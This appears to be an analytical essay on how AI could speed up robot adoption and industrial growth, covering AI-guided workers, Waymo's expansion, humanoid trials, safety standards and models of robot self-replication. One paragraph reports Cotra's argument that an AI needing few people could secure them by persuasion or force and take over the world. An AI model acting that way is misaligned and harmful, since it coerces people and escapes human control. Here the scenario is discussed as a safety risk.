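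Doubling the number of manual workers is plausible only if the new workers have equipment to use. A second shift could nearly double the output of a factory that closes at five o'clock. But steelworks and chemical plants already run day and night, so they have no idle shift to fill, and extra lorry drivers would need extra lorries. However, the new workers would be beginners, and guidance helps beginners most.

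A more cautious calculation might take BCG's result as a quarter less time per job, which is 1.33 times the output, and use the bottom of the range for firms. If half as many people again took up manual work, output would rise by

1.33 × 1.7 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4 times

The last number is a guess, and shortages of materials could keep the total lower still. Gains might be larger in poorer countries, where many firms are further behind the best. Even a threefold rise would be enormous by historical standards, and a much smaller one could shorten the wait for robots if it came in the industries that robot production depends on. Epoch estimates that plants making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers, and finding that many looks much easier if AI guidance can train them in weeks.

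### Thousands of people or tens of millions?

Cotra and Lee disagree by a factor of thousands about how many people an economy run by AI would still need if AI supplied all the knowledge. Ajeya Cotra asked whether a thousand people without special skills, wearing cameras and earpieces, could keep a population of AI systems running. In her scenario, they would work alongside millions of robots and do the tasks the robots couldn't, as people do in today's most automated factories.

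Timothy Lee agreed that AI could direct a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people, though he later said he wasn't sure of the number. He thought it would take so many because the tasks left for people are spread across many places. For example, people climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings to connect cables. If robots do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, someone still has to be at that mine for the other 1%.

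Suppose, for illustration, that an AI economy has 100,000 mines, power stations, factories and other sites, and that each needs one person present at all times. A week has 168 hours, so each site needs 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks. That makes 420,000 people in total, even if each has only ten minutes of real work a day.

The AI could reduce the number of people it needs by keeping spare parts in stock and sending travelling crews to sites that can wait a day for a repair. It could also close small mines and rely on a few large ones. Rare tasks are harder to eliminate because there are so many kinds, and each occurs too seldom to justify designing a machine for it. Lee seems right that thousands of people would be too few for anything like today's economy. His estimate of tens of millions is harder to defend for an economy that has dropped most consumer goods and services, like the one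 Binder describes. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, but nobody has made the detailed count she wants.

The number of people an AI needs matters for safety as well as output. Cotra points out that once an AI needed only hundreds or thousands of people, it might find enough of them by persuasion or force. In an earlier post, Cotra argued that AI systems could plausibly take over the world while still relying on people for key physical tasks. A long wait for robots would therefore offer less protection than it seems to.

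### Working through a robot

A skilled person can also control a robot remotely. Such teleoperation would let a technician in Manila repair a pump in Chile, which partly answers Lee's point about geography. The company Telexistence has used operators in the Philippines to help robots restock convenience stores in Japan.

Remote operation with one operator per robot moves labour without saving any. It can still be worthwhile if wages are much lower where the operator lives. The gain is bigger when the robot mostly works alone. Physical Intelligence's robot in a commercial laundry needed help 8% of the time, so one person could look after at most 12 such robots (1 / 0.08 = 12.5). The real number would be lower, because two robots sometimes get stuck at once.

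Teleoperation lets people control robots that AI can't yet control well enough, but someone still has to build the robots. Operators also can't feel what the robot touches, and the communication delay makes quick corrections difficult. Householders may object to a stranger seeing inside their homes through a robot's cameras. For most repairs in the next few years, a local person following an AI's instructions through an earpiece would be cheaper and more dexterous than a teleoperated robot.

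### Taking orders from an AI

A few people already have an AI manager. Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, put AI agents in charge of a shop there and a café in Stockholm. The shop's agent, Luna, hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026).

The workers have had to make up for a lot of mistakes. Willison (2026) quotes the company's account of how the café's agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. Mona then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff explained that they would probably explode. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that the café was struggling to make a profit. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that when two customers visited the San Francisco shop, Luna was offline and the employee had no authority to take any payment. An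 industrial worker who had learned to depend on instructions from an earpiece could be just as stuck if the AI went offline, perhaps partway through repairing a pump.

Bad advice could also injure someone. A worker could be scalded, for example, if the AI mistakes an open valve for a closed one. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026) argues that companies should test smart glasses with the noise, gloves, oil, poor connections and outdated instructions that workers face, and should be able to trace who is responsible for an error. The glasses may also record what each worker does and when. These records help explain accidents, but they also let an employer examine every pause a worker takes.

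People may refuse to work like this, and Lee hopes they would. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that workers might lose some freedom in exchange for higher output. They think wages for physical work could rise, since AI would make other work less valuable, but an influx of former office workers could push them back down. Pay might also become more equal, because people who follow the same instructions are easier to replace with one another. Experienced mechanics would then have good reason not to wear a camera that records their work to train the AI.

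## Why do robots that work still take years to spread?

A robot that works can still take years to spread, because it has to save money at each customer's site, run for long periods without help and meet safety rules written mostly for older machines. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened its service to the public in 2020 and had about 4,000 cars six years later. Better AI would greatly shorten some of these delays, but it would do less to reduce the need for permission and evidence.

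### When a robot pays for itself

Binder makes the simplest case for rapid adoption. If a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of labour that costs $30 an hour, it saves $5,040 a week and pays for itself in six weeks.

Few employers would turn that down, but the calculation assumes that the robot never stops, works as fast as a person and costs nothing to install or maintain. The second column below uses made-up assumptions that are less generous.

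| | Binder's case | Cautious case |
|---|---|---|
| Price, including integration | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| Scheduled hours per week | 168 | 80 |
| Speed compared with a person | 100% | 50% |
| Share of scheduled hours it actually runs | 100% | 70% |
| Upkeep per week | $0 | $200 |
| Hours of human work replaced per week | 168 | 28 |
| Saving per week | $5,040 | $640 |
| Time to pay for itself | 6 weeks | 2.7 years |

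The weekly saving in the cautious case is

80 × 0.5 × 0.7 × $30 − $200 = $640

and $90,000 / $640 is about 141 weeks. A buyer would hesitate over a payback time of 2.7 years if the robot might last only three.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. At human speed, the robot in the cautious case would pay for itself in 14 months, and without the integration cost it would take 11. But if the worker it replaced earned $10 an hour, it would save only $80 a week and take more than 21 years to pay for itself. The same robot could therefore be worth buying in Germany but not in Vietnam. Brookings' *The Last Mile Problem in AI* criticises much of the economic research on AI for considering only whether automation is technically feasible, not whether it makes economic sense.

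Employers may also do better by waiting. Suppose the $90,000 price is falling by 30% a year. An employer who waits a year pays $27,000 less for the robot but gives up about $33,000 in labour savings. Those amounts are close, and next year's robot will probably be faster too. In Binder's case, waiting a year would cost $262,000, almost nine times the price of the robot. Adoption could therefore speed up suddenly as robots improve, because employers would no longer have this reason to wait.

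### Twenty steps in a row

As with the toys that Figure's robot tidied, small failure rates add up over a long job. Suppose a job has 20 steps, the robot succeeds at each one 99% of the time, and one failure ruins the job. The chance that it finishes is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

so it fails nearly one job in five. To finish 99% of its jobs, it would have to succeed at 99.95% of the steps, which means failing once in 2,000 steps instead of once in 100. This is one reason why an impressive demonstration can come years before a useful product.

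A robot that can correct its own mistakes doesn't need to be so precise. If an AI caught and fixed nine mistakes out of ten, the robot in the example would finish 98% of its jobs without getting any better at the individual steps.

This works for a dropped box but not for a dropped glass or an injured pedestrian. When mistakes are irreversible, customers and regulators want evidence that they are rare, and rare events take a long time to measure. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill people no more often than American drivers do. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

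Waymo now drives about 50 million miles every three months, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that rate, it covers 275 million miles in less than a year and a half. A large fleet can produce the evidence quickly, but a company needs some of it before anyone will let it run one.

### How many robots can one person look after?

Most working robots still need people to help when they get stuck. If each robot needs help once every T minutes and each intervention takes m minutes, one person can look after at most T / m robots.

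| Time between interventions | Length of each | Most robots per person | If the person is busy half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 minute | 10 | 5 |
| 1 hour | 1 minute | 60 | 30 |
| 1 hour | 10 minutes | 6 | 3 |
| 8 hours | 10 minutes | 48 | 24 |

The last column is more realistic, because robots sometimes get stuck at the same time. If problems arise at random and vary in length, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait for help as

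wait = m × b / (1 − b)

where b is the share of time the helper is busy. With ten-minute interventions, a robot waits ten minutes on average if the helper is busy half the time, and an hour and a half if the helper is busy 90% of the time.

Helpers' wages can easily cancel out everything a robot saves. In the cautious case above, a helper who earns $30 an hour and looks after 30 robots adds $80 a week to the cost of each, which lengthens the payback time from 2.7 years to 3.1. A helper who can manage only three robots adds $800 a week to the cost of each, more than the $640 it saves. Shortening interventions saves as much helper time as making them rarer, so a robot that a remote helper can restart with one click has a big advantage over one that needs somebody to walk across a warehouse and reset it.

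Waymo's cars need little remote help. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that they stopped for it 161,824 times in California between July and September 2026, or about once every 200 miles. If we guess that the cars average 15 miles an hour and that each stop takes two minutes of a helper's time, one person could in theory look after about 400 cars. For the robot in the commercial laundry, which needed help 8% of the time, the limit was 12 robots per person. But Waymo also needs people to clean and charge the cars and collect any that break down.

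### Waymo's first six years of public service

Waymo is the best test of how fast a capable robot spreads, because it has carried paying passengers without a driver for years.

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Google starts its self-driving car project |
| 2015 | A blind man rides alone in one of the cars in Austin, Texas |
| 2020 | Waymo opens a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area |
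| August 2023 | California lets Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour |
| May 2025 | About 1,500 cars provide 250,000 paid rides a week |
| October 2026 | About 4,000 cars serve 15 US metropolitan areas |

*Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) gives the number of areas and puts the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles. Waymo's expansion has sped up. It opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles across five service areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

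The service is less widespread than the number of cities it operates in suggests. Bloomberg estimated that it had more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). Those three cities had roughly 70% of the fleet, while several of the newer cities had a hundred cars or fewer.

Waymo completed about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier. By Bloomberg's estimates, California had nearly 60% of Waymo's cars, so if cars elsewhere were equally busy, the national total was roughly 600,000 rides a week.

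Waymo's fleet doubled about once a year between May 2025 and October 2026. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company now plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, which would require doubling about every six months. Waymo also reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), which would require doubling the fleet in about ten weeks.

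### What has held Waymo back?

Technical problems account for most of the eleven years before 2020, because the cars couldn't yet drive safely enough without a person inside. They also slowed expansion afterwards. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, Binder attributes this to the need to map each new city and build custom software for it, which he thinks a system with human-level intelligence wouldn't need. Waymo has since opened three cities at once, which suggests that this work has become quicker or that the company now does more of it in parallel.

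Problems still come up after the cars are in service. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 and resumed at the end of July. Its California rides fell from about 315,000 a week in June to 288,000 in July and August, and Hubbard thinks the pause is a likely reason. Safety didn't get worse as the fleet grew, though. Waymo reported six collisions per million miles in California in the third quarter, counting even minor contact, which was the lowest rate in the seven quarters of comparable data.

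Regulation has delayed Waymo in some places. California's motor-vehicle department decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and a separate commission decides whether the company may charge passengers. The commission approved service in San Diego in mid-August 2026, and Waymo opened there about two weeks later, so the approval was probably the last thing delaying the launch.

Arizona placed few restrictions on driverless cars from the start, yet Phoenix had only a little over 500 of them after six years of public service. Something other than regulation must have limited the fleet there.

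Robots that work take years to spread partly because expansion is expensive. Other Bets, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*. Not all of that loss is Waymo's, because the division has other businesses. Investors are clearly willing to pay for growth, and Waymo had just borrowed $5 billion when its plan for 20,000 cars became public. If a fully equipped car costs $100,000, which is a guess, another 16,000 would use up about a third of the loan. Waymo would also have to pay for depots, chargers and staff, and cover its losses until the service makes a profit.

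Demand may also limit how fast working robots spread. In the third quarter, Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles in California than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides, and they had no passenger for 47.9% of the miles. The fleet may have grown faster than demand, or Waymo may have been preparing to serve new areas. If demand was the problem, more cars in the same neighbourhoods would mostly have added empty miles.

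The slow spread since 2020 has several causes. Better AI would have helped most with the technical delays, and it might have cut the losses by reducing the need for engineers and remote helpers. It would have done less to speed up California's approvals or to persuade more people in Phoenix to give up their own cars.

### Starship's delivery robots

Waymo's caution is understandable because its cars carry people at high speed. Starship Technologies makes a much simpler and safer robot, a six-wheeled box that delivers groceries and meals along pavements at walking pace. It doesn't need hands because shop staff load it and the customer opens the lid. Two co-founders of Skype started the company in 2014, and it began regular service in Milton Keynes, England, in 2018. By October 2025 Starship reported more than nine million deliveries, but it still had only about 2,700 robots.

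Starship's delivery robots are light and slow, so they are unlikely to kill anyone, and the company didn't need hundreds of millions of miles of safety evidence. But it needed permission to use the pavement, and some cities were hostile. In December 2017, San Francisco limited delivery robots to nine in the whole city.

The other difficulty is that each delivery earns little. Suppose a robot brings in $2 a trip and a round trip takes half an hour. Even if it never waited for an order, it would earn $4 an hour, so a remote helper paid $30 an hour would have to look after eight robots just to cover the helper's wages. University campuses became one of Starship's main markets because, unlike most suburbs, they have thousands of customers living close together and a single landowner who can give permission.

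Starship's experience suggests that solving control and safety isn't enough to make a robot spread quickly. A robot that does only one cheap job can run out of good places to work. A more general robot would have an advantage, since it could do other work when there were no lunch orders to deliver.

### Humanoids on trial

Most companies that use humanoids for industrial work are still testing them. BMW was expanding its trials in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and Leipzig in June 2026, according to eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026). At Spartanburg, a Figure robot moves components from containers into trolleys. In Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026), BMW logistics manager Ulrich Wieland says the robots are "still slower than humans" but stresses that they are improving quickly.

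Other carmakers have chosen similar work. Mercedes is testing humanoids from the American company Apptronik for sorting and handling components. Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, wants its robots to organise parts for the people who assemble the cars. These jobs suit today's robots because a dropped part rarely stops the production line, whereas a badly fitted one might. But the savings are limited to the labour these jobs require. If moving parts made up 5% of a factory's labour costs, a robot that did all of it for free would cut those costs by only 5%.

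The largest customer plan of late 2026 is also very cautious. GXO, a logistics company that runs warehouses for other businesses, has worked with Apptronik since 2024. According to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026), the rollout depends on several steps:

1. From 2027, the companies will test Apptronik's Apollo robots in working warehouses on jobs such as picking, packing, sorting and moving boxes.
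2. They will measure each job separately against agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations.
3. If the results are good enough, the first deployment will start in North America in late 2027.
4. The total could then rise to 1,000 robots worldwide within four years.

So the first full deployment would come about three years after the companies began working together. GXO employs more than 150,000 people, so even 1,000 robots would be fewer than one for every 150 workers. The world's factories shipped 16 times that many humanoids in one quarter of 2026, so supply isn't the constraint. GXO will pay for the robots as a service instead of buying them. Under such contracts, the supplier can bear much of the cost if a robot breaks down or soon becomes obsolete, so customers have less reason to wait.

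Some experts doubt that humanoids make sense in car factories. Ben Armstrong, who runs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, says they can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs more cheaply. Car factories have already automated much of their work, so there may be less left to gain. General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs. Its product chief, Sterling Anderson, thinks hands are useful in a factory but isn't sure legs are.

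Armstrong's criticism is weaker for a job that takes two hours a day and changes every few months, because nobody would build a special machine for it. A humanoid could do several such jobs, but only if it can switch between them without weeks of engineering. Current trials mostly test one job at a time.

Workers also affect how fast robots spread. Carscoops reports that Hyundai's workers have gone on strike over Boston Dynamics. Companies like General Motors push in the other direction by grading their suppliers on how many workers they replace with robots.

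### Safety rules for robots that can fall

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. Its first part covers the robot itself and is for manufacturers. The second part covers the whole application, including the tool, the material and the surroundings, because an otherwise harmless arm becomes dangerous when it holds a knife.

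If a robot has no fence around it, engineers can protect people in two main ways. They can limit the robot's force and speed so that a collision wouldn't cause injury, or they can use sensors to make it slow down and stop when someone comes close. The second method needs enough distance for the robot to stop in time:

distance = walking speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + the robot's own movement + a safety margin

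Safety engineers commonly assume that people walk at 1.6 metres a second. If an arm reacts and stops within half a second, a person covers up to 0.8 metres. If a humanoid needs two seconds to crouch into a stable position before it cuts its power, the person covers 3.2 metres, and the other two terms add to that distance. In a busy warehouse, a robot that had to stop whenever someone came that close would get little done.

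The safety standard ISO 10218 is written for robots that stay put when they stop. A separate standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively, on legs or wheels, but the committee was still drafting it in 2025. Without an established standard, a manufacturer has no agreed test that it can pass once and show to every customer, so each buyer has to assess the danger for itself or keep the robots away from people. In homes, a different standard applies, ISO 13482 for personal-care robots, and a family can't fence off the space where a robot works.

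The rules are also awkward for general-purpose robots, because the assessment covers a particular use. A robot that switches from stacking boxes to carrying hot soup may need a new one. AI could write most of the assessment and simulate thousands of accidents, but someone would still have to measure how hard the real robot hits things and how far it travels before it stops.

Safety rules could also speed up adoption once they exist. A certificate that insurers and regulators trust would let a thousand warehouses rely on the same tests, whereas now each has to run its own.

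### What electric motors and tractors suggest

Economic historians have found that even very useful inventions can take decades to change how people work. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), Paul David studied the electrification of American factories. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Their share didn't pass half until about 1920. The Dispatch gives similar dates and puts the end of the transition in the 1940s.

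Factory buildings contributed more to the delay than the motors did. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor saved little. The big gains came when every machine had its own motor. Owners could then put the machines in the order the work required, build cheaper single-storey factories and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But these changes usually required a new building, and few owners would abandon a steam-powered factory that still made money. David calculated that the growth of electric motors could account for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations.

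A humanoid in an old factory resembles the single large motor, because it fits the existing layout but misses most of the gains. Those may come from factories designed for robots, which will take longer to appear. Companies that need a new building anyway can design it for robots from the start.

Other machines also spread slowly. According to The Dispatch, farmers in the American Wheat Belt began using tractors in the 1920s, but wide adoption in the Corn Belt took another 20 years. Automatic telephone switchboards took nearly a century to replace manual ones. Arena Magazine's *The Diffusion Dilemma* says that productivity often falls at first when a technology with many uses arrives, because people have to learn how to work with it.

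Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over almost two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the delay fell by about 4.3 years for each decade later the technology was invented. The 45-year average is therefore a poor forecast for robots, because it includes technologies as old as steamships.

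The 45 years also differ from the robotics lag because Comin and Hobijn estimated how long a technology took to reach each country, including poor countries far from where it began. A robot might reach Japan within a year of its invention and still take twenty more to become common there. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* distinguishes adoption, when people and firms choose to use a product, from diffusion, when they change their processes, organisations and laws to suit it. In David's factories, buying the motor was adoption, and rebuilding the factory around it was part of diffusion, which was slower.

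### Would AI workers be more like new recruits?

Binder doesn't think this history applies well to AGI. He expects AI workers to enter the economy more like skilled labourers than like cars or trains. A car needs roads, fuel stations and people who have learned to drive, but a skilled recruit can walk into an existing workplace, read the instructions, ask questions and start work. He also points out that people have taken up generative AI faster than they took up the personal computer or the internet.

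Economies can absorb workers much faster than they absorbed electric motors. In 1980 about 125,000 Cubans arrived in Florida within a few months, and those who settled in Miami increased its labour force by about 7%. The economist David Card found almost no effect on the city's wages or unemployment, though George Borjas later argued that the wages of the least educated workers fell sharply. Even if Borjas is right, Miami's employers found work for the newcomers in far less than the forty years that electric motors took to spread.

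The comparison with recruits also applies to integration, because an AI with a person's general ability could do most of the integration work itself. In the cautious case, removing the integration cost alone shortens the payback time from 2.7 years to 11 months.

The comparison with hiring a person fits AI software much better than it fits robots. An employer doesn't have to buy, charge or repair a new employee's body. Employers can also hire someone for a week's trial, and they already know roughly how much a person can lift and how likely a person is to fall and injure a customer. Generative AI spread quickly because people could use it on phones and computers they already owned, but somebody has to build, pay for and insure each robot. Renting robots by the hour would make them more like employees, but the supplier would then have to finance them.

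A robot that can do a job may still need permission to do it, as people often do. A skilled nurse or electrician who moves to another country may wait months for a licence, and Waymo's cars needed approval in California even though they could already drive there. A record of safe work can shorten this delay.

Binder accepts that diffusion could delay an industrial explosion, but he calls a few years of delay a rounding error because AGI might arrive in 2030 or in 2050. That is reasonable for estimating the date of the explosion, but those few years may be most of the time robots take to spread after AGI arrives.

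His reply is most convincing for new factories, mines and warehouses where one company owns the site and can keep the public out. Electrification was slow largely because old buildings were still profitable, and an investment boom would add many new ones. Managers at these new sites could plausibly put capable robots to work within months of receiving them. In hospitals and homes, a few years of trials seem likely even with excellent AI, because doctors and families will want to see how the first robots behave before they accept more.

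## How fast could robots multiply once they build robots?

Once machines can do all the work of making more machines, their number could probably double about once a year, even with today's production methods. The first doubling would take longer, because the economy would at first make too little machinery and metal to grow that fast. In Binder's most detailed model, energy production doubles four to five years after full automation and again about two years later. These figures are estimates of what is physically possible if investors and governments allow it.

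### A network that copies itself

Davidson and Hadshar, at Forethought, expect robots to multiply through a whole set of factories that make parts for one another's machines. No single robot has to build a copy of itself. For example, a robot's gearbox is made with a machine tool, the machine tool needs cast iron, and the foundry needs ore, electricity and a building. Robots could work at every one of these sites, and each site would receive new equipment made by the others.

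The parts of the network have to grow together. If the number of robots doubles but the electricity supply doesn't, many of the new robots will stand idle.

Today's factories already make equipment for more factories, but the number of factories doesn't double every year because a workforce takes much longer to raise than a car plant takes to build. As Binder points out, extra factories would have nobody to staff them, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could make the workers too, it would be worth reinvesting far more.

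### Forethought's two estimates

Davidson and Hadshar first ask how long manufacturing takes to produce as much value as its own buildings and machines are worth. US manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital:

5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

Forethought's page gives both amounts in billions, which must be a mistake. Using data from the same government agency, Binder puts the total for all private equipment and structures in the US at about $27 trillion, and manufacturing must account for more than 0.02% of that. The mistake doesn't affect the ratio.

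A doubling time of two years is only a starting estimate. Labour makes up roughly half the cost of producing physical capital, and robots would cost something too, but Davidson and Hadshar think running factories day and night would more than offset these costs. They also expect AI management to shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less. That factor draws on their weak estimates of how much AI could improve workers and firms in the human-labour stage. Without it, the doubling time stays nearer two years.

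Their other estimate is of how soon a humanoid could pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would earn $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar think five months is too short, because the price of a robot today covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. Suppose, with an invented share, that $20,000 of the price pays for a factory whose owner recovers the cost over ten years. If factories have to double in T years, the owner must recover the cost in T years instead, and that part of the price rises to $200,000 / T. The robot then pays for itself when

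240,000 × T = 80,000 + 200,000 / T

which gives T ≈ 1.1 years. Building factories unusually fast would also cost more. Davidson and Hadshar arrive at one to two years, then reduce this to about a year because AI would replace expensive engineers and managers.

They rightly put less weight on this method, because it values a robot's work at today's wages, which would fall if millions of robots competed for the same jobs. They also conclude more cautiously in their appendix than in their main text, giving an initial doubling time of "a few years". For comparison, solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years when demand was high, while the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

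### The fastest possible growth

In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder bases his calculation on physical inputs instead of wages. He starts with the input-output tables he used to work out which industries a machine economy needs. He then adds government data on what equipment and buildings each industry owns and how quickly they wear out. Input-output tables can give accurate projections a few years ahead. In 1945 their inventor, Wassily Leontief, used them to project how much steel the US would need in 1950, and was within a couple of percentage points.

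A tiny economy with 100 identical machines shows how the calculation works. A machine can either build one new machine a year or generate enough power for one other machine to do so. If 80 machines build and 20 generate power, the economy makes only 20 new machines a year, because 60 builders have no electricity. With 50 of each, it makes 50. No other split does better, so the highest growth rate is 50% a year. If new machines start work at once, their number doubles every

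ln 2 / 0.5 ≈ 1.4 years

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the best balance for any number of industries. With all output reinvested, what the industries produce must equal what they use up, plus replacements for worn-out equipment, plus new equipment:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of each industry. For each dollar of output, A gives the inputs an industry uses up, D the replacements it needs, and B the equipment and buildings it must own. The growth rate g is the same for every industry, and a computer finds the mix of industries that can sustain the highest g.

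The table gives the doubling times that result for the US. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Added to the calculation | Plants keep today's hours | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Construction takes time | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
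| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

"Doubling every year" therefore describes an economy that reinvests everything. The last row is closer to a society whose people also want to consume some of the gains, and such a society would still grow about ten times as fast as rich countries do now.

In the economy that grows fastest, construction rises from under 5% of output today to nearly 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%. Robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4%, so cheaper robots would make little difference. If robots and computing cost nothing, the doubling time would fall only from 1.2 years to 1.1. If they cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, it would rise to 2.1 years. His assumption of $30,000 per robot body could therefore be badly wrong without changing the overall conclusion.

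Raw materials matter more, mainly because of oil. Binder finds that building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. An economy that ran entirely on electricity would double in about 1.4 years with nuclear power or 1.5 years with solar panels and batteries, if plants ran day and night and construction took no time. The solar figure is too optimistic because it includes only four hours of battery storage. Binder agreed with a reader who objected that this isn't enough for reliable power.

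Binder's results and Forethought's agree, but they aren't independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and his colleague Constantin Arnscheidt with the idea behind their manufacturing estimate, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments. Binder also repeated the calculation with data from 18 rich countries and got similar growth rates, which is a better check than the agreement with Forethought.

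### Reaching that speed

The economy can grow at its maximum rate only once it has the right mix of industries. Binder uses a simple model to show how long a small automated sector would take to catch up with the rest of the economy.

Let K be the value of the machines and buildings in the automated sector. The sector reinvests all its output, so it grows by itself at the rate g. The rest of the economy has a constant output Y and puts a share s of it into the automated sector each year. Then

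dK/dt = gK + sY

If the sector starts from nothing, the solution is

K(t) = (sY / g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Let κ be the capital needed to produce one dollar of output a year. Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the old economy, which happens when K = κY. Solving for the time T gives

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gκ/s)

With g at 0.6 a year and κ at 3, the doubling takes 4.5 years if 13% of output is invested and 12.5 years if 0.1% is. Binder reports about five and twelve years. The US already puts about 13% of its output into physical capital, so the larger investment would mean redirecting all of it. Investing 130 times less delays the doubling by only about eight years because the sector's own growth soon exceeds the outside investment. The growth rate matters more. If g were 0.3, the doubling would take about 7 years with the larger investment and 23 with the smaller.

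The formula assumes that the new sector can buy whatever it needs, but machine tools and construction crews are in limited supply. Binder's full model therefore tracks 71 industries, each limited by the equipment it has. An imaginary planner decides what to build, and household consumption can't fall below today's level. Machinery and metal production double within months because they start so small. Electricity takes the longest to double because power stations are expensive and already make up a large part of the economy. Every industry needs energy, so Binder treats energy production as the best single measure of the economy's size.

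| Share of output reinvested | Average construction delay | First doubling of energy | Next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 1.9 more years |
| 50% | 6 months | 4.3 years | 2.3 more years |
| 30% | 6 months | 5.3 years | 3.2 more years |
| 50% | 1 year | 5.8 years | 2.6 more years |
| 30% | 1 year | 6.7 years | over 3.3 more years |

Converting existing buildings and machines would save at most a few months, because most are either in use for things people need or, like houses, useless for making machines.

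All the times in the table assume that plants run day and night from the start. Running day and night cuts the first doubling from 4.3 years to 2.4 if there is no construction delay and no limit on reinvestment. But the model has only about 20 million robots by the fourth year, so people would have to work many of the early night shifts.

The 71 industries are also too broad to reveal a shortage of one part. A precision gearbox counts as machinery, and the model lets machinery output double within months, whereas Epoch's component limits suggest that gearboxes could delay humanoid production for years. Advanced computer chips raise the same problem, and one reader thought they could well be the main bottleneck. Binder doubted it, since chips are a small part of the capital needed, but he hadn't studied the question in detail. A part's share of total cost is a poor guide to how quickly its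 makers can expand, so I expect some shortages that the model doesn't show.

### Why later doublings could be faster

Products usually get cheaper as companies make more of them, a pattern called a learning curve. Davidson and Hadshar collect estimates of how many times production has to double before the cost halves: about three for the economy as a whole, between one and two and a half for hardware, and up to ten for energy and chemicals. They expect between one and five for robots. They assume that halving the cost of making a robot lets the robot population double twice as fast.

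Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and halves each time production doubles a certain number of times. The table shows how long nine doublings, a 512-fold increase, would take.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|
| Costs never fall | 9 years |
| 5 | 7 years |
| 3 | 5.3 years |
| 1 | 2 years |

The rule probably exaggerates the speed-up. Robots are a tiny part of Binder's fast-growing economy, so the costs of buildings, metals and power stations would also have to fall. Davidson and Hadshar accept that any type of capital that improves more slowly could hold back the rest.

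Construction delays also become more important as growth speeds up. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder considers an economy in which each dollar of capital produces a dollars of new capital a year, which start work after a delay of τ years. Its growth rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−gτ)

If *a* is 1 and the delay is six months, the economy doubles about every 12 months. If machines became ten times as productive (*a* = 10), it would double about every three months, which is less than four times as fast. Growing much faster than that would require a shorter delay, and steps such as waiting for concrete to set limit how short it can get.

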